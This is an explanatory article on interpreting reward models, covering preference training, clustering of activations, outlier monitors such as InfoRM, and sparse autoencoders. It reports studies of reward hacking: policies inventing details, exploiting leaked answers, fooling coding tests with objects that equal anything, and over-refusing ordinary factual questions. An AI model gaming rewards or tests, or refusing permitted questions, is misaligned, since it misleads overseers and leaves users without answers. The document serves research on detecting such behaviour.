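# Finding the hidden response categories behind a reward model's scores

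## How a reward model scores a response

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how highly people would rate the response. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A response may score well because it is accurate, long, flattering or confident in tone, but the score doesn't show which. A language model trained on the scores tends to pick up whatever raises them. Researchers therefore look for categories, meaning any properties that separate some responses from others inside the reward model.

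In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the open reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two answers to a prompt about the function of mitochondria in a cell. It gave 1.23 to a one-sentence answer about energy and −0.92 to a long answer that wrongly described mitochondria as the place where cells build proteins. The first answer is both more accurate and shorter, and the scores alone don't show whether accuracy, length or both made the difference.

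### From language model to reward model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its last component, the output layer, takes a vector of a few thousand numbers and turns it into one number for every token in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more. To build a reward model, developers usually start from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. They remove the output layer and attach a much smaller one, the scalar head, which turns the same vector into a single number:

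r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and h(x, y) is the vector the network has computed by the end of the response. The head multiplies each entry of h by a weight from the list w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. Training adjusts the head and usually the network beneath it. Some papers, particularly Anthropic's, call a reward model a "preference model".

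The training data are comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model learned from every pair within a ranking. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. With labels that noisy, it makes sense to model the probability of a preference rather than a fixed verdict, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

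P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 73%. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

During training, developers minimize the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the judge actually made:

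loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. The push weakens as the model gets a pair right by a wider margin. Its strength is one minus the probability the model gave to the judge's choice, which is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. The model gets no information about why the judge preferred one response, so using any property that helps predict the choice will lower the loss, whether or not the judge cared about it.

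### Why only differences within a prompt count

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the difference at 1.0, the probability at 73% and the loss at 0.31. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because the judges only compare responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A score of 3 on a question about cooking and a score of 1 on a question about tax law therefore don't show that the cooking answer is better.

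Differences between scores have a fixed meaning, at least in theory. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) converts them into the Elo ratings used in chess. A difference of one unit equals about 174 Elo points, which corresponds to a 73% win rate for the higher-scoring response.

If a reward model gives high scores to every response to a programming question, good or bad, then anyone who pools scores from all prompts to look for categories will find that code blocks seem to be rewarded, when they only mark the kind of question. Comparing each response with others to the same prompt, for instance by first subtracting the prompt's average score, avoids this mistake. InstructGPT's developers shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but a single shift for the whole dataset doesn't remove offsets that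 differ between prompts.

Scores can also differ strangely between responses to the same prompt. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a question with several correct answers. A widely used Skywork reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles there that year. Taken at face value, a gap of 18 means that about one judge in 65 million would prefer the answer "Farah". Jack Sock, who did not win, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah. A preference for singles players would not explain the gap between Barbora Strýcová (−1.7) and Hsieh Su-wei (−8.2), who won the doubles title together. It is hard to infer categories from a few scores, which is a good reason to look at the vectors from which the scores are computed.

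### Activations, and where to read them

A language model is a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds one vector for each token of the text. These vectors are the model's activations. Each layer adds to the vectors it receives and passes the results to the next layer. The Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries.

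The network processes text from left to right, so the vector at any token can depend only on that token and those before it. The scalar head therefore reads the vector at the last token, the only one that can reflect the whole response. This token is usually a special marker that closes the response, and the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. Researchers who want one vector per response usually take it from the last token too. Huo and colleagues use the last token's vector at the top layer and call it the "preference representation" because it is what the head receives.

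Others read activations from earlier layers. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use the last token's activations at the middle layer. They argue that early layers mostly assemble tokens into words and late layers mostly predict the next token, so the middle is the best place to look for meaning. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* covers every token at six layers between 2 and 20 of a seven-billion-parameter reward model, and reports that the later layers were harder to interpret.

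The choice of layer involves a trade-off. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied the scalar head to the activations of every layer to find the depth at which the score gap between a preferred and a rejected response reached half its final size. This happened about 90% of the way through the layers in the Skywork model, and between 64% and 78% in ArmoRM, a reward model that combines 19 separate ratings into one score. The measurement is rough because training fits the head only to the last layer. Still, it suggests that the middle layers of a model like Skywork mostly hold a description of the response, which later layers turn into a score. Categories found in those middle layers may be easier to name, but it is less certain that they affect the score.

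### What developers do with the score

The main use is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, called the policy, writes responses to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Developers do not let the policy chase the score freely, because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what it learned from. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point. The policy π is then trained to maximize

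E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. A larger KL weight β penalizes drift more, which means weaker optimization. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt doesn't change which policy is best here either, since every policy would gain the same amount.

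In practice, the penalty comes off the score of each response, a form that goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019):

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

A response that the policy has become ten times as likely to write receives a penalty of 2.3β. Some recent experiments set β to 0.005 and scale scores to a standard deviation of one. The penalty is then about 0.012, which a very small advantage in score can outweigh.

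The other common use, best-of-N sampling, involves no training. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger N gives the reward model more influence, but even at N = 256 the KL divergence from the original policy is at most about 4.5 (the bound is log N − (N − 1)/N), and best-of-N can only pick from what the policy already writes. Over hundreds of steps, reinforcement learning can build up a habit that was very rare at the start.

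A reward model's score is a proxy for the quality it is meant to measure. Reward hacking is raising the score without improving that quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shows the usual pattern. With more optimization against the reward model, people first liked the summaries more, then less, until higher scores went with lower human preference.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), for example, a reward model built on the open language model Qwen3 scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than an honest admission of uncertainty. The researchers trained two small policies against it, then asked them about some 300 studies, laws, novels and companies that do not exist. The policies invented details 97% to 100% of the time, a modest rise from 83% and 95% before training. The choice of reward model made a bigger difference.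 A second one, built on Llama, did not favour invention in the same way, and the same two policies, trained against it instead, invented details in only 17% and 30% of cases. However, they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically by explaining how to look the answer up.

### Represented, associated, causal

A researcher who says that a reward model "has a category" for verbose responses could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

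It could mean that verbosity is *represented*, so that someone can read it off the activations. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier fitted to activations with labelled examples. Huo and colleagues trained probes to tell verbose responses from succinct ones. The probe was right 78.3% of the time on the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with no scalar head, and 79.5% of the time on those of FsfairX, a reward model from the same Llama 3 family. Verbosity is almost as easy to find in the model that doesn't score responses, which suggests that a property can be represented without affecting a score. The formula for the head also allows this. The score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 entries in the top-layer vector, so the vector can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score, and a probe may succeed along any of them. *Understanding AI from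 the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanies the property.

The researcher could mean that verbosity is *associated* with the score, so that among responses to the same prompt, the verbose ones score higher or lower on average. Checking this requires only scores and a way to recognize verbosity. But verbose responses may also differ from the others in other ways that affect the score. In the mitochondria example, the long answer was also wrong, so its length may not be why it scored lower.

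The claim could also be causal, meaning that making a response more verbose while keeping everything else the same changes its score. The average change is the property's score effect. Researchers can edit the text, though it is hard to change only one property, such as length, or they can edit the model's activations. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* edits the activations. Switching off a component that responds to "I don't know" raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02.

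The head's arithmetic shows how much each part of the network contributes to the final sum, but it doesn't replace such experiments. Nadaf tested only one pair of responses for each of three kinds of preference in each of two models, and in none of the six cases did the size of a component's contribution reliably predict the effect of swapping its output between the two responses. For one pair in the Skywork model, a block in the last layer contributed 5.60 units, more than any other component, yet swapping its output had almost no effect on the score. Swapping the output of a block in the first layer moved the score by 30.31, which is less surprising given that the first layer's output still carries the words themselves.

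A known flaw in a reward model does not show whether training will make a property more common. The policies that learned to invent facts also tended to agree with a user's wrong suggestion. Wang and colleagues found that the reward models neither penalised nor favoured this, scoring such answers about the same as answers that resisted the suggestion, while stronger judge models scored them far lower. The tendency changed by at most 0.09 after training in every combination of policy and reward model.

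A property's effect on the score does not by itself determine whether training will make the property more common. Training cannot reinforce a property that the policy never shows, however well it would score. A property with no effect of its own can also spread if it tends to occur with one that raises the score. For example, if the reward model favours headers and lists, and responses with them tend to be long, then responses may grow longer. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases its predictions on the within-prompt covariance, which measures how far a property and the score rise together among the policy's own responses to the same prompt.

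## Grouping whole responses by their activations

Clustering sorts responses into groups with similar activations, without needing labels. Someone then reads each group to find out what its members have in common. A group might consist of apologies, or of responses that share a feature nobody had thought to look for. A probe, by contrast, can find a feature such as verbosity in a reward model's activations only if a researcher has already thought of it and labelled examples.

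### The procedure

A researcher starts with a set of prompts, several responses to each, and the reward model's score for every response. The responses should come from the policy that developers intend to train.

The next step is to choose one vector per response, usually the one at the last token. The exact choice may matter little. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) studied ordinary language models and got similar results from the last token, the average over the response's tokens, and the token with the highest activations. But including the prompt in the average made the clusters of preferred and rejected responses indistinguishable.

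Even a vector taken from the response alone mostly reflects the topic. Two answers about tax law, one good and one bad, usually resemble each other more than either resembles a poem. To remove the topic, the researcher subtracts the average vector of all responses to the same prompt:

z_ij = h_ij − h̄_i

Here h_ij is the vector for response j to prompt i, and h̄_i is the average for prompt i. If a prompt has only two responses, subtracting the average leaves two vectors that differ only in sign. Preference datasets often contain only two responses per prompt, in which case the researcher has to generate more. The subtraction also removes only what all responses to a prompt share, so if the model represents length differently in code and in poetry, that difference remains.

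Vectors with 4,096 entries are hard to cluster. In so many dimensions, the distances between pairs of points tend to become similar, and variation in thousands of unimportant directions can obscure the few that matter. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on, and the researcher might keep only the first 50. However, PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary, regardless of their effect on the score, so it can discard a direction with little variation that the scalar head weights heavily. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses PCA without clustering to split preferences into components at a reward model's final layer, so each response has some amount of every component instead of belonging to a group.

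The most common clustering algorithm is k-means. It places K centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance between points and their centres, and puts every response in exactly one cluster. Density methods such as DBSCAN instead join points that have enough neighbours within a chosen radius, and leave isolated points out. They don't require K in advance, but the radius similarly affects how many clusters they find.

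There is usually no correct K. One guide is the silhouette score, which compares a response's average distance to its own cluster (a) with its average distance to the nearest other cluster (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 2 and b is 5, the silhouette is 0.6. A value near zero means that the response lies on the border between two clusters. It also helps to rerun the algorithm with different random starting positions and samples of prompts, and to prefer a K at which the same responses are consistently grouped together.

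Finally, people or a language model read examples from each cluster and suggest a name for it. A good test of the name is whether a second reader who has not seen the examples can use it to sort new responses correctly.

### How much of the score the clusters explain

Clusters can be easy to name and still have nothing to do with the score. The share of score variance that they explain is

share = Σ_k n_k (r̄_k − r̄)² / Σ_i (r_i − r̄)²

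where n_k is the number of responses in cluster k, r̄_k is their average score, r_i is the score of response i and r̄ is the average of all scores. Suppose six responses to one prompt fall into two clusters, with scores of 3, 4 and 5 in the first and 1, 2 and 3 in the second. The overall average is 3, and the squared differences from it add up to 10. The cluster averages are 4 and 2, each one unit from 3, which gives 3 · 1 + 3 · 1 = 6 for the top of the fraction. The clusters explain 6/10 of the variance, and the rest is variation within them.

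With more than one prompt, the researcher has to subtract each prompt's average from its scores first. Suppose three answers about cooking score 1, 2 and 3, three answers about programming score 11, 12 and 13, and the clusters separate only the two topics. The clusters explain 150/154, or 97%, of the variance in the raw scores, but none of the variance that remains after the subtraction.

Some of the share is due to chance. Splitting n responses into K random groups explains (K − 1)/(n − 1) of the variance on average, which is 20% in the six-response example but only 0.6% for 64 clusters and 10,000 responses. Adding clusters can also always raise the share, up to 100% when every response has its own cluster. It is safer to estimate the cluster averages on some prompts and test them on others.

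A high share can be circular too. At the top layer the score is a weighted sum of the same vector that the algorithm clusters, so the clusters may be little more than high, middling and low scores. The researcher can avoid this by using an earlier layer, or by removing the part of each vector that lies along the head's weights w before clustering:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

Even then, the share measures association, not cause.

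### Ordinary reward models

No published study appears to have taken an ordinary reward model through this whole procedure without labels. The closest is by Huo and colleagues, who start from human ratings of six known properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each property they group responses by rating and use k-means to compute a centre for each group. They then measure how far a new response's top-layer vector lies from each centre:

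d = ‖h − c‖

Huo and colleagues take a short distance as a sign that the reward model relied on that property. This method cannot reveal a property missing from the list. The inference is also doubtful, because a reward model can represent verbosity without using it in the score. The distances may be more useful for judging how far to trust a score. Huo and colleagues report that using them this way raised a trained policy's win rate by 5.2 percentage points on AlpacaEval, a test for chatbots.

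Galatolo and Beloucif's results from ordinary language models give some idea of what to expect. They found that the activations of preferred and rejected responses mostly overlap, although their centres are clearly apart. The gap between the centres was 2.63 to 3.75 standard deviations by their measure, more than three times the conventional threshold for a large effect. But a linear probe distinguished preferred from rejected responses correctly only about 60% of the time on one dataset and a little over 75% on another. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many small differences can add up to a large distance between averages without producing separate groups.

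### A reward model with a compressed middle

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, changed the reward model itself. An ordinary scalar head reads a vector that also contains a great deal of information with no bearing on people's preferences. InfoRM first compresses this vector into a much smaller one, with 128 entries in the best-performing version. The space of these smaller vectors is the latent space. Training aims to maximize

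I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S | Y)

X is the text, S is the compressed vector and Y is the judge's choice between two responses. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours keeping whatever helps predict the choice. The second penalizes keeping other details of the text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for long texts, so the researchers use an approximation. For each response the network produces an average m and a spread u for every entry of the compressed vector, then draws s = m + u · ε, where ε is random noise. A small network g turns s into a score. The loss for a pair of responses is

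loss = −log σ(g(s_chosen) − g(s_rejected)) + λ · [KL(p_chosen ‖ p₀) + KL(p_rejected ‖ p₀)]

The first part is the usual loss for a reward model. In the second, p_chosen and p_rejected are the distributions the network draws the two compressed vectors from, and p₀ is a fixed bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. To carry a detail of the text through the noise, the network has to make p_chosen and p_rejected differ from p₀, which raises the loss. Details that don't help predict the judge's choice therefore tend to disappear.

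The researchers used this space to compare a policy's responses before and after training against an ordinary reward model. They asked GPT-4 to mark responses that showed known signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution, ignoring the request or repeating meaningless text. Most of the marked responses lay far from anything the policy had written before training. They found the same pattern on 16 datasets.

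To measure it, they defined the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). They cluster the trained policy's responses with DBSCAN, find the centre c_k of each cluster C_k, and measure the distance d_k from that centre to the nearest response from before training. The index weights each distance by the size of the cluster:

d_k = min over s in S₀ of ‖c_k − s‖

CSI = Σ_k |C_k| · d_k

S₀ is the set of responses from before training. Suppose 95 of 100 responses form a cluster whose centre is 0.1 away from the nearest old response, and the other five form a cluster whose centre is 6 away. The index is 95 × 0.1 + 5 × 6 = 39.5, mostly from the five. Because the index is a sum, its values at two points in training are comparable only if the number of responses is the same.

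When the policy trained against the ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed much lower when the policy trained against InfoRM. The researchers suggest stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes.

Their follow-up uses a different distance. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how far each response lies from the whole cloud of old responses, taking the cloud's shape into account:

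D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance. μ is the average of the old responses' compressed vectors, and the matrix Σ describes how much those vectors vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. Suppose the old responses have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the two directions are uncorrelated. A response 1 unit from the average in the first direction has a distance of 1, which is unremarkable. The same step in the second direction gives a distance of 10. The Euclidean distance is 1 in both cases.

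If the old responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, the square of this distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so each new response gets a p-value. The researchers measure how severe the hacking is by the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01. In theory, about 1% of ordinary responses should fall below that threshold. The actual share may differ because the researchers first discard extreme old responses and apply a further transformation that makes hacked responses stand out.

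The tests covered four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. The responses that GPT-4 marked as hacked were again consistently the distant ones. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The choice of distance measure mattered in a comparison on Llama 2. Hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, which the earlier index uses, and cosine distance did not separate them either.

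The researchers also subtracted a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training. On prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the Llama 2 policy with this penalty in 39.2% of comparisons and the one without it in 16.3%, with ties in the rest. On helpfulness prompts, the difference was small, 28.2% against 24.2%. The harmlessness result gives better evidence than the plots do that the distant responses were worse, although GPT-4 was again the judge.

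Both papers note that ordinary reward models do not show this pattern clearly. Their activations are more spread out, and an outlier among them is often not a hacked response. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to the compression. Clustering an ordinary reward model's activations therefore may not put hacked responses in a separate group. InfoRM can still be used to monitor a policy that trains against another reward model, as it was when the index jumped. This can show that the policy's responses have become unusual, but not which category in the other reward model caused the change, because excessive caution and meaningless repetition both register only as distance from normal responses.

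### Clustering the policy instead

Two methods from 2026 also use clusters to find reward hacking, but they examine the policy, and their clusters describe how it cheats. Both work in settings where a program checks the answers and there is no learned reward model.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) cluster responses by their gradients in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. The gradient for a response is the list of changes to the policy's weights that would make the policy more likely to write that response. The idea is that copying a leaked answer and solving a problem involve different computations, even if the written reasoning looks the same. The researchers compute gradients for small add-on matrices in five layers, compress each response's gradient to 1,024 numbers and use k-means to split the responses into two clusters. A language model then labels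 one cluster as hacking, based on the 16 responses nearest to each centre.

In one test, the researchers hid the correct answer to each maths problem in its ID number. To identify the responses that used this leak, they replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one and checked whether the policy still solved the problem. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of leak-using responses that were flagged with the share of flagged responses that had used the leak. At training step 10, clustering gradients scored 0.76, and clustering activations from the same layers scored 0.66. On programming problems with a similar leak, gradients scored about 0.8, while a language model that read the written reasoning scored about 0.1.

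The clusters were also useful for training. The researchers stopped a training run on the maths problems early, then continued it using only responses that their method judged honest. The policy then solved 37.1% of problems without relying on the leak, compared with 32.0% when they picked correct responses at random and 5.7% when they let the original training continue.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) clusters activations at every token, using a framework called Representational Effective Theory. It studies a coding model that has learned to fool its tests, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A small network compresses the activations up to each token into 128 numbers. It is trained to predict the next set of 128 numbers from the current one, which requires no labels, although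 the training texts include invented examples of hacking. The method then subtracts the overall mean, scales every vector to the same length, runs k-means with 64 clusters and merges these into 12 groups. Another language model names the clusters and groups from excerpts, without being told which passages contain hacking.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used labels only afterwards, to pick out the groups in which most tokens were part of a hack. On 553 new responses, these groups contained 93.3% of all hacking tokens, and 72.0% of the labelled tokens in them were hacking, compared with about 8% of labelled tokens overall. That share rose to 81.1% when the small network also learned from hacking labels. The paper's near-perfect detection results come from a separate monitor that had such labels, and they did not test the unlabelled version as a monitor.

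The two sets of numbers are not comparable because one method classifies whole responses and the other classifies single tokens. But both show that unlabelled clusters can correspond to a behaviour that matters, at least when the behaviour is common and very different from the alternative. Flattery or a confident tone may affect a reward model's activations less.

### What can go wrong

Clusters depend on choices that have no right answer, such as the clustering method and the number of clusters. On the maths problems at step 10, Wang and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.75 from k-means with two clusters, 0.72 with three and 0.63 with four. HDBSCAN, a density-based method, scored 0.57. Different random starts made little difference, but the number of clusters could change during training. On a set of logic questions, the gradients formed roughly two clusters at step 10 and three at step 25,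 and detection got worse because the method still assumed two.

K-means handles rare categories especially badly because it tends to produce clusters of similar size. When about 92% of the maths responses had become hacks, leaving few that weren't, the F1 score fell to 0.16 from 0.67 five steps earlier. With a reward model, the rare category would instead be the habit to detect. K-means would probably group a habit that appears in 1% of a policy's responses into a larger cluster, even if a high score were about to make it common.

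Some clusters are still topics, even after the subtraction. An easy way to check is to count how many prompts each cluster's responses come from. If nearly all of them come from a few prompts, the cluster is probably a topic, whereas a style should appear in some of the responses to many different prompts.

A cluster's name can fit its central examples but not the rest. At one point in the programming experiment, the language model judged all 16 central responses in the "honest" cluster to be honest, but the test with altered hints confirmed only 54.8% of the whole cluster as honest. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to a lenient judge, though the responses nearest the centre may also have been more often honest than the rest. Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe one group as reasoning about the evaluation, but it contains both plans to cheat and legitimate worries about output format. The code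 for one kind of cheating fell into a different group, along with ordinary final answers.

Mislabelling a cluster does more harm if someone uses the label in training. *Silence the Judge* (2026) tests a method that splits a policy's activations into two clusters, treats one as the good responses, and rewards responses close to its centre. If the clusters actually separated long responses from short ones, training would reward length.

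The most basic limitation of k-means is that it puts each response in only one cluster, even though a response can be long, flattering and wrong at the same time. Ten independent yes-or-no properties can combine in 1,024 ways. With fewer clusters than that, some clusters must mix combinations, and the average score of a mixed cluster does not show which property produced it. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by describing each response with several features.

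## Splitting activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe a long, polite and wrong response as a sum of three features, one for each property, and reuse each feature for other responses with that property. Ten properties need ten features, instead of a cluster for every combination. Properties often overlap in preference data. Liu, Miao and colleagues point out in *BiasReducer* (2026) that the preferred response in a pair may be both longer and more confident than the other, so the difference between the two responses' activations mixes length and confidence.

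### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns from activations recorded at one layer of the reward model. The reward model itself doesn't change. The SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations z, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The vector d_i is the direction of feature i in activation space. The number of features, M, is usually several times the number of entries in x, for example 32,000 features for about 4,000 entries. Training adjusts W_e, b_e, b_d and all the directions to minimize

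loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because there are more features than entries in x, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild x exactly, but most of them use thousands of features and are impossible for a reader to interpret. The penalty favours solutions with few active features, but makes the reconstruction less exact.

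The sparsity penalty also shrinks the activations of useful features, so one variant, the Gated SAE, computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Another variant, the TopK SAE, uses no penalty and instead keeps the K largest activations, where K is often 64, and sets the others to zero.

As with clusters, a person or a language model has to guess each feature's name from examples, here the passages on which it is most active. To avoid guessing, Liu and colleagues reserve some features for properties they chose in advance, such as length and confidence, and use labelled examples and rewritten responses to tie each feature to its property. This makes the names reliable but gives up the chance of finding a property nobody had thought of.

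If the SAE reads the vector that goes into the scalar head, each feature's share of the score follows from the head's weights w:

r ≈ z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + z_M(w · d_M) + constant

Suppose the features for long, polite and wrong responses have activations of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.8, and the products w · d are 0.5, 0.4 and −1.5. Length then adds 1.0 to the score, politeness adds 0.6, and wrongness subtracts 1.2. Nadaf includes this calculation in the reward-lens software but has not yet reported results from it. Zhang and colleagues build it into the reward model itself, so the score is a sum over features. For an SAE at an earlier layer, the formula gives only a feature's direct contribution, because later layers may amplify the feature, cancel it or use it to compute something else.

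### What the features leave out

The reconstruction is never perfect, and a small error can change the score a lot. Like PCA, an SAE can miss a direction that the head weights heavily, because its loss treats errors in all directions equally.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, measured how much a reward model's scores change when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. They used reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and SAEs that other researchers had trained on the original language model. Replacing the activations at one of the first ten layers changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points. Beyond those layers, the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude and the scores became erratic. Sun and colleagues think that reward-model training alters the later layers most, so SAEs from the original model no longer fit them. This is a reason to train the SAE on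 the reward model itself, although that takes more compute.

An SAE can also spread one concept over many features. It might have separate features for the "https", the slashes and the ".com" in a link. Removing only one of these features shows only part of the reward model's reaction to links.

A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose an SAE has a feature for links in general and another for shopping links, with perpendicular directions of length 1. A shopping link activates both at strength 1, which adds 2λ to the loss. If the specific feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same vector alone with an activation of 1.41, which adds only 1.41λ. The general feature then stays off for shopping links, even though they are links. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for such nested pairs of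 features, this arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty even when the reconstruction is perfect either way. A general feature can therefore look less important to the score than the concept it is named after.

### Ranking tens of thousands of features

Most features have little to do with the score, and there are too many to read them all, so researchers usually rank them before interpreting them. They rank features either by how much their activations differ between chosen and rejected responses or by their estimated effect on the score.

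Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use the difference in activation. They add up each feature's activation over all chosen responses (h⁺) and over all rejected ones (h⁻), and compute

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. It keeps rare features from reaching the top by chance. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500, or 0.4. A rare feature with totals of 3 and 0 scores only 0.03, but would score the maximum of 1 without C.

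Other groups use the same idea with different statistics. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) studies models that score each step of a mathematical solution, and ranks their features by a t-statistic for the difference between reward-hacking and normal samples. Sun and colleagues compare pairs of answers, one with Markdown formatting and one without, and favour features whose activation differs by a similar amount in every pair.

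These rankings take little compute, but they don't use the reward model's score. If people tended to choose longer responses, a feature for length will rank high even if it has no effect on the score.

The direct way to measure a feature's effect is ablation. The researcher subtracts the feature's contribution from the activations,

x′ = x − z_i d_i

lets the remaining layers run as usual, and compares the new score with the old one. Subtracting from the original x, rather than from the reconstruction x̂, keeps the SAE's error out of the comparison. But each feature needs its own run of the network on every batch of text, which is expensive with 32,000 features.

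Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. It uses the slope of the score with respect to each feature's activation, which the network's ordinary training machinery can compute for every feature in a single backward pass:

change in score when feature i is removed ≈ −z_i · ∂r/∂z_i

The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the activation falls to zero. Suppose a feature lowers the score by the square of its activation, and the activation is 2. Removing the feature would raise the score by 4, but the slope at 2 is −4, so the estimate is −2 × −4 = 8, twice the true effect. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the current activation and zero. The slopes at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 average −2, so the estimate becomes −2 × −2 = 4, which is correct. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language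 Models* (2024) uses ten steps. The number of passes grows with the number of steps, but not with the number of features.

Even so, the estimates are rough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared simple attribution patching, without the averaging, with real interventions on the connections inside a language model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. Researchers can use them to shortlist features, but they still need to ablate the features on the list, and they will miss any feature whose effect is wrongly estimated to be near zero.

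### Riggs and Brinkmann's experiment

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues had briefly tried sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 and 410 million parameters to see what the models had learned about reward during RLHF. In 2024 Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann ran a larger experiment, described in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, on a separate preference model. This model was a 6.9-billion-parameter version of GPT-J, an early open language model, and was trained on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses.

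Brinkmann trained Gated SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, using 125 million tokens of web text and dialogue. Riggs scored about 155,000 pairs of responses and kept the 2,000 with the largest score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Riggs then used attribution patching with four steps of integrated gradients to find the 300 most important features, and ablated those one at a time. This took about 100 times less compute than ablating all 32,000.

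Riggs also tested the features' names by writing new responses. If a feature stands for thanking, adding thanks to a response should change the score, and ablating the feature should undo the change.

One feature responded to "I don't know" and lowered the score. In a test where "I don't know" was the intended answer, that response scored −7.19, below both an irrelevant statement about the capital of France and a "yo mama" joke. Ablating the feature raised the score of every response on which it was active, but "I don't know" still scored lower than the alternatives. Punctuation accounted for part of the remaining gap.

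Links also lowered the score, through separate features for pieces such as the "://" after "https" and the slash after ".com". A response with a made-up link scored below the irrelevant fact about Paris. Ablating the five most important link features together did not close the gap.

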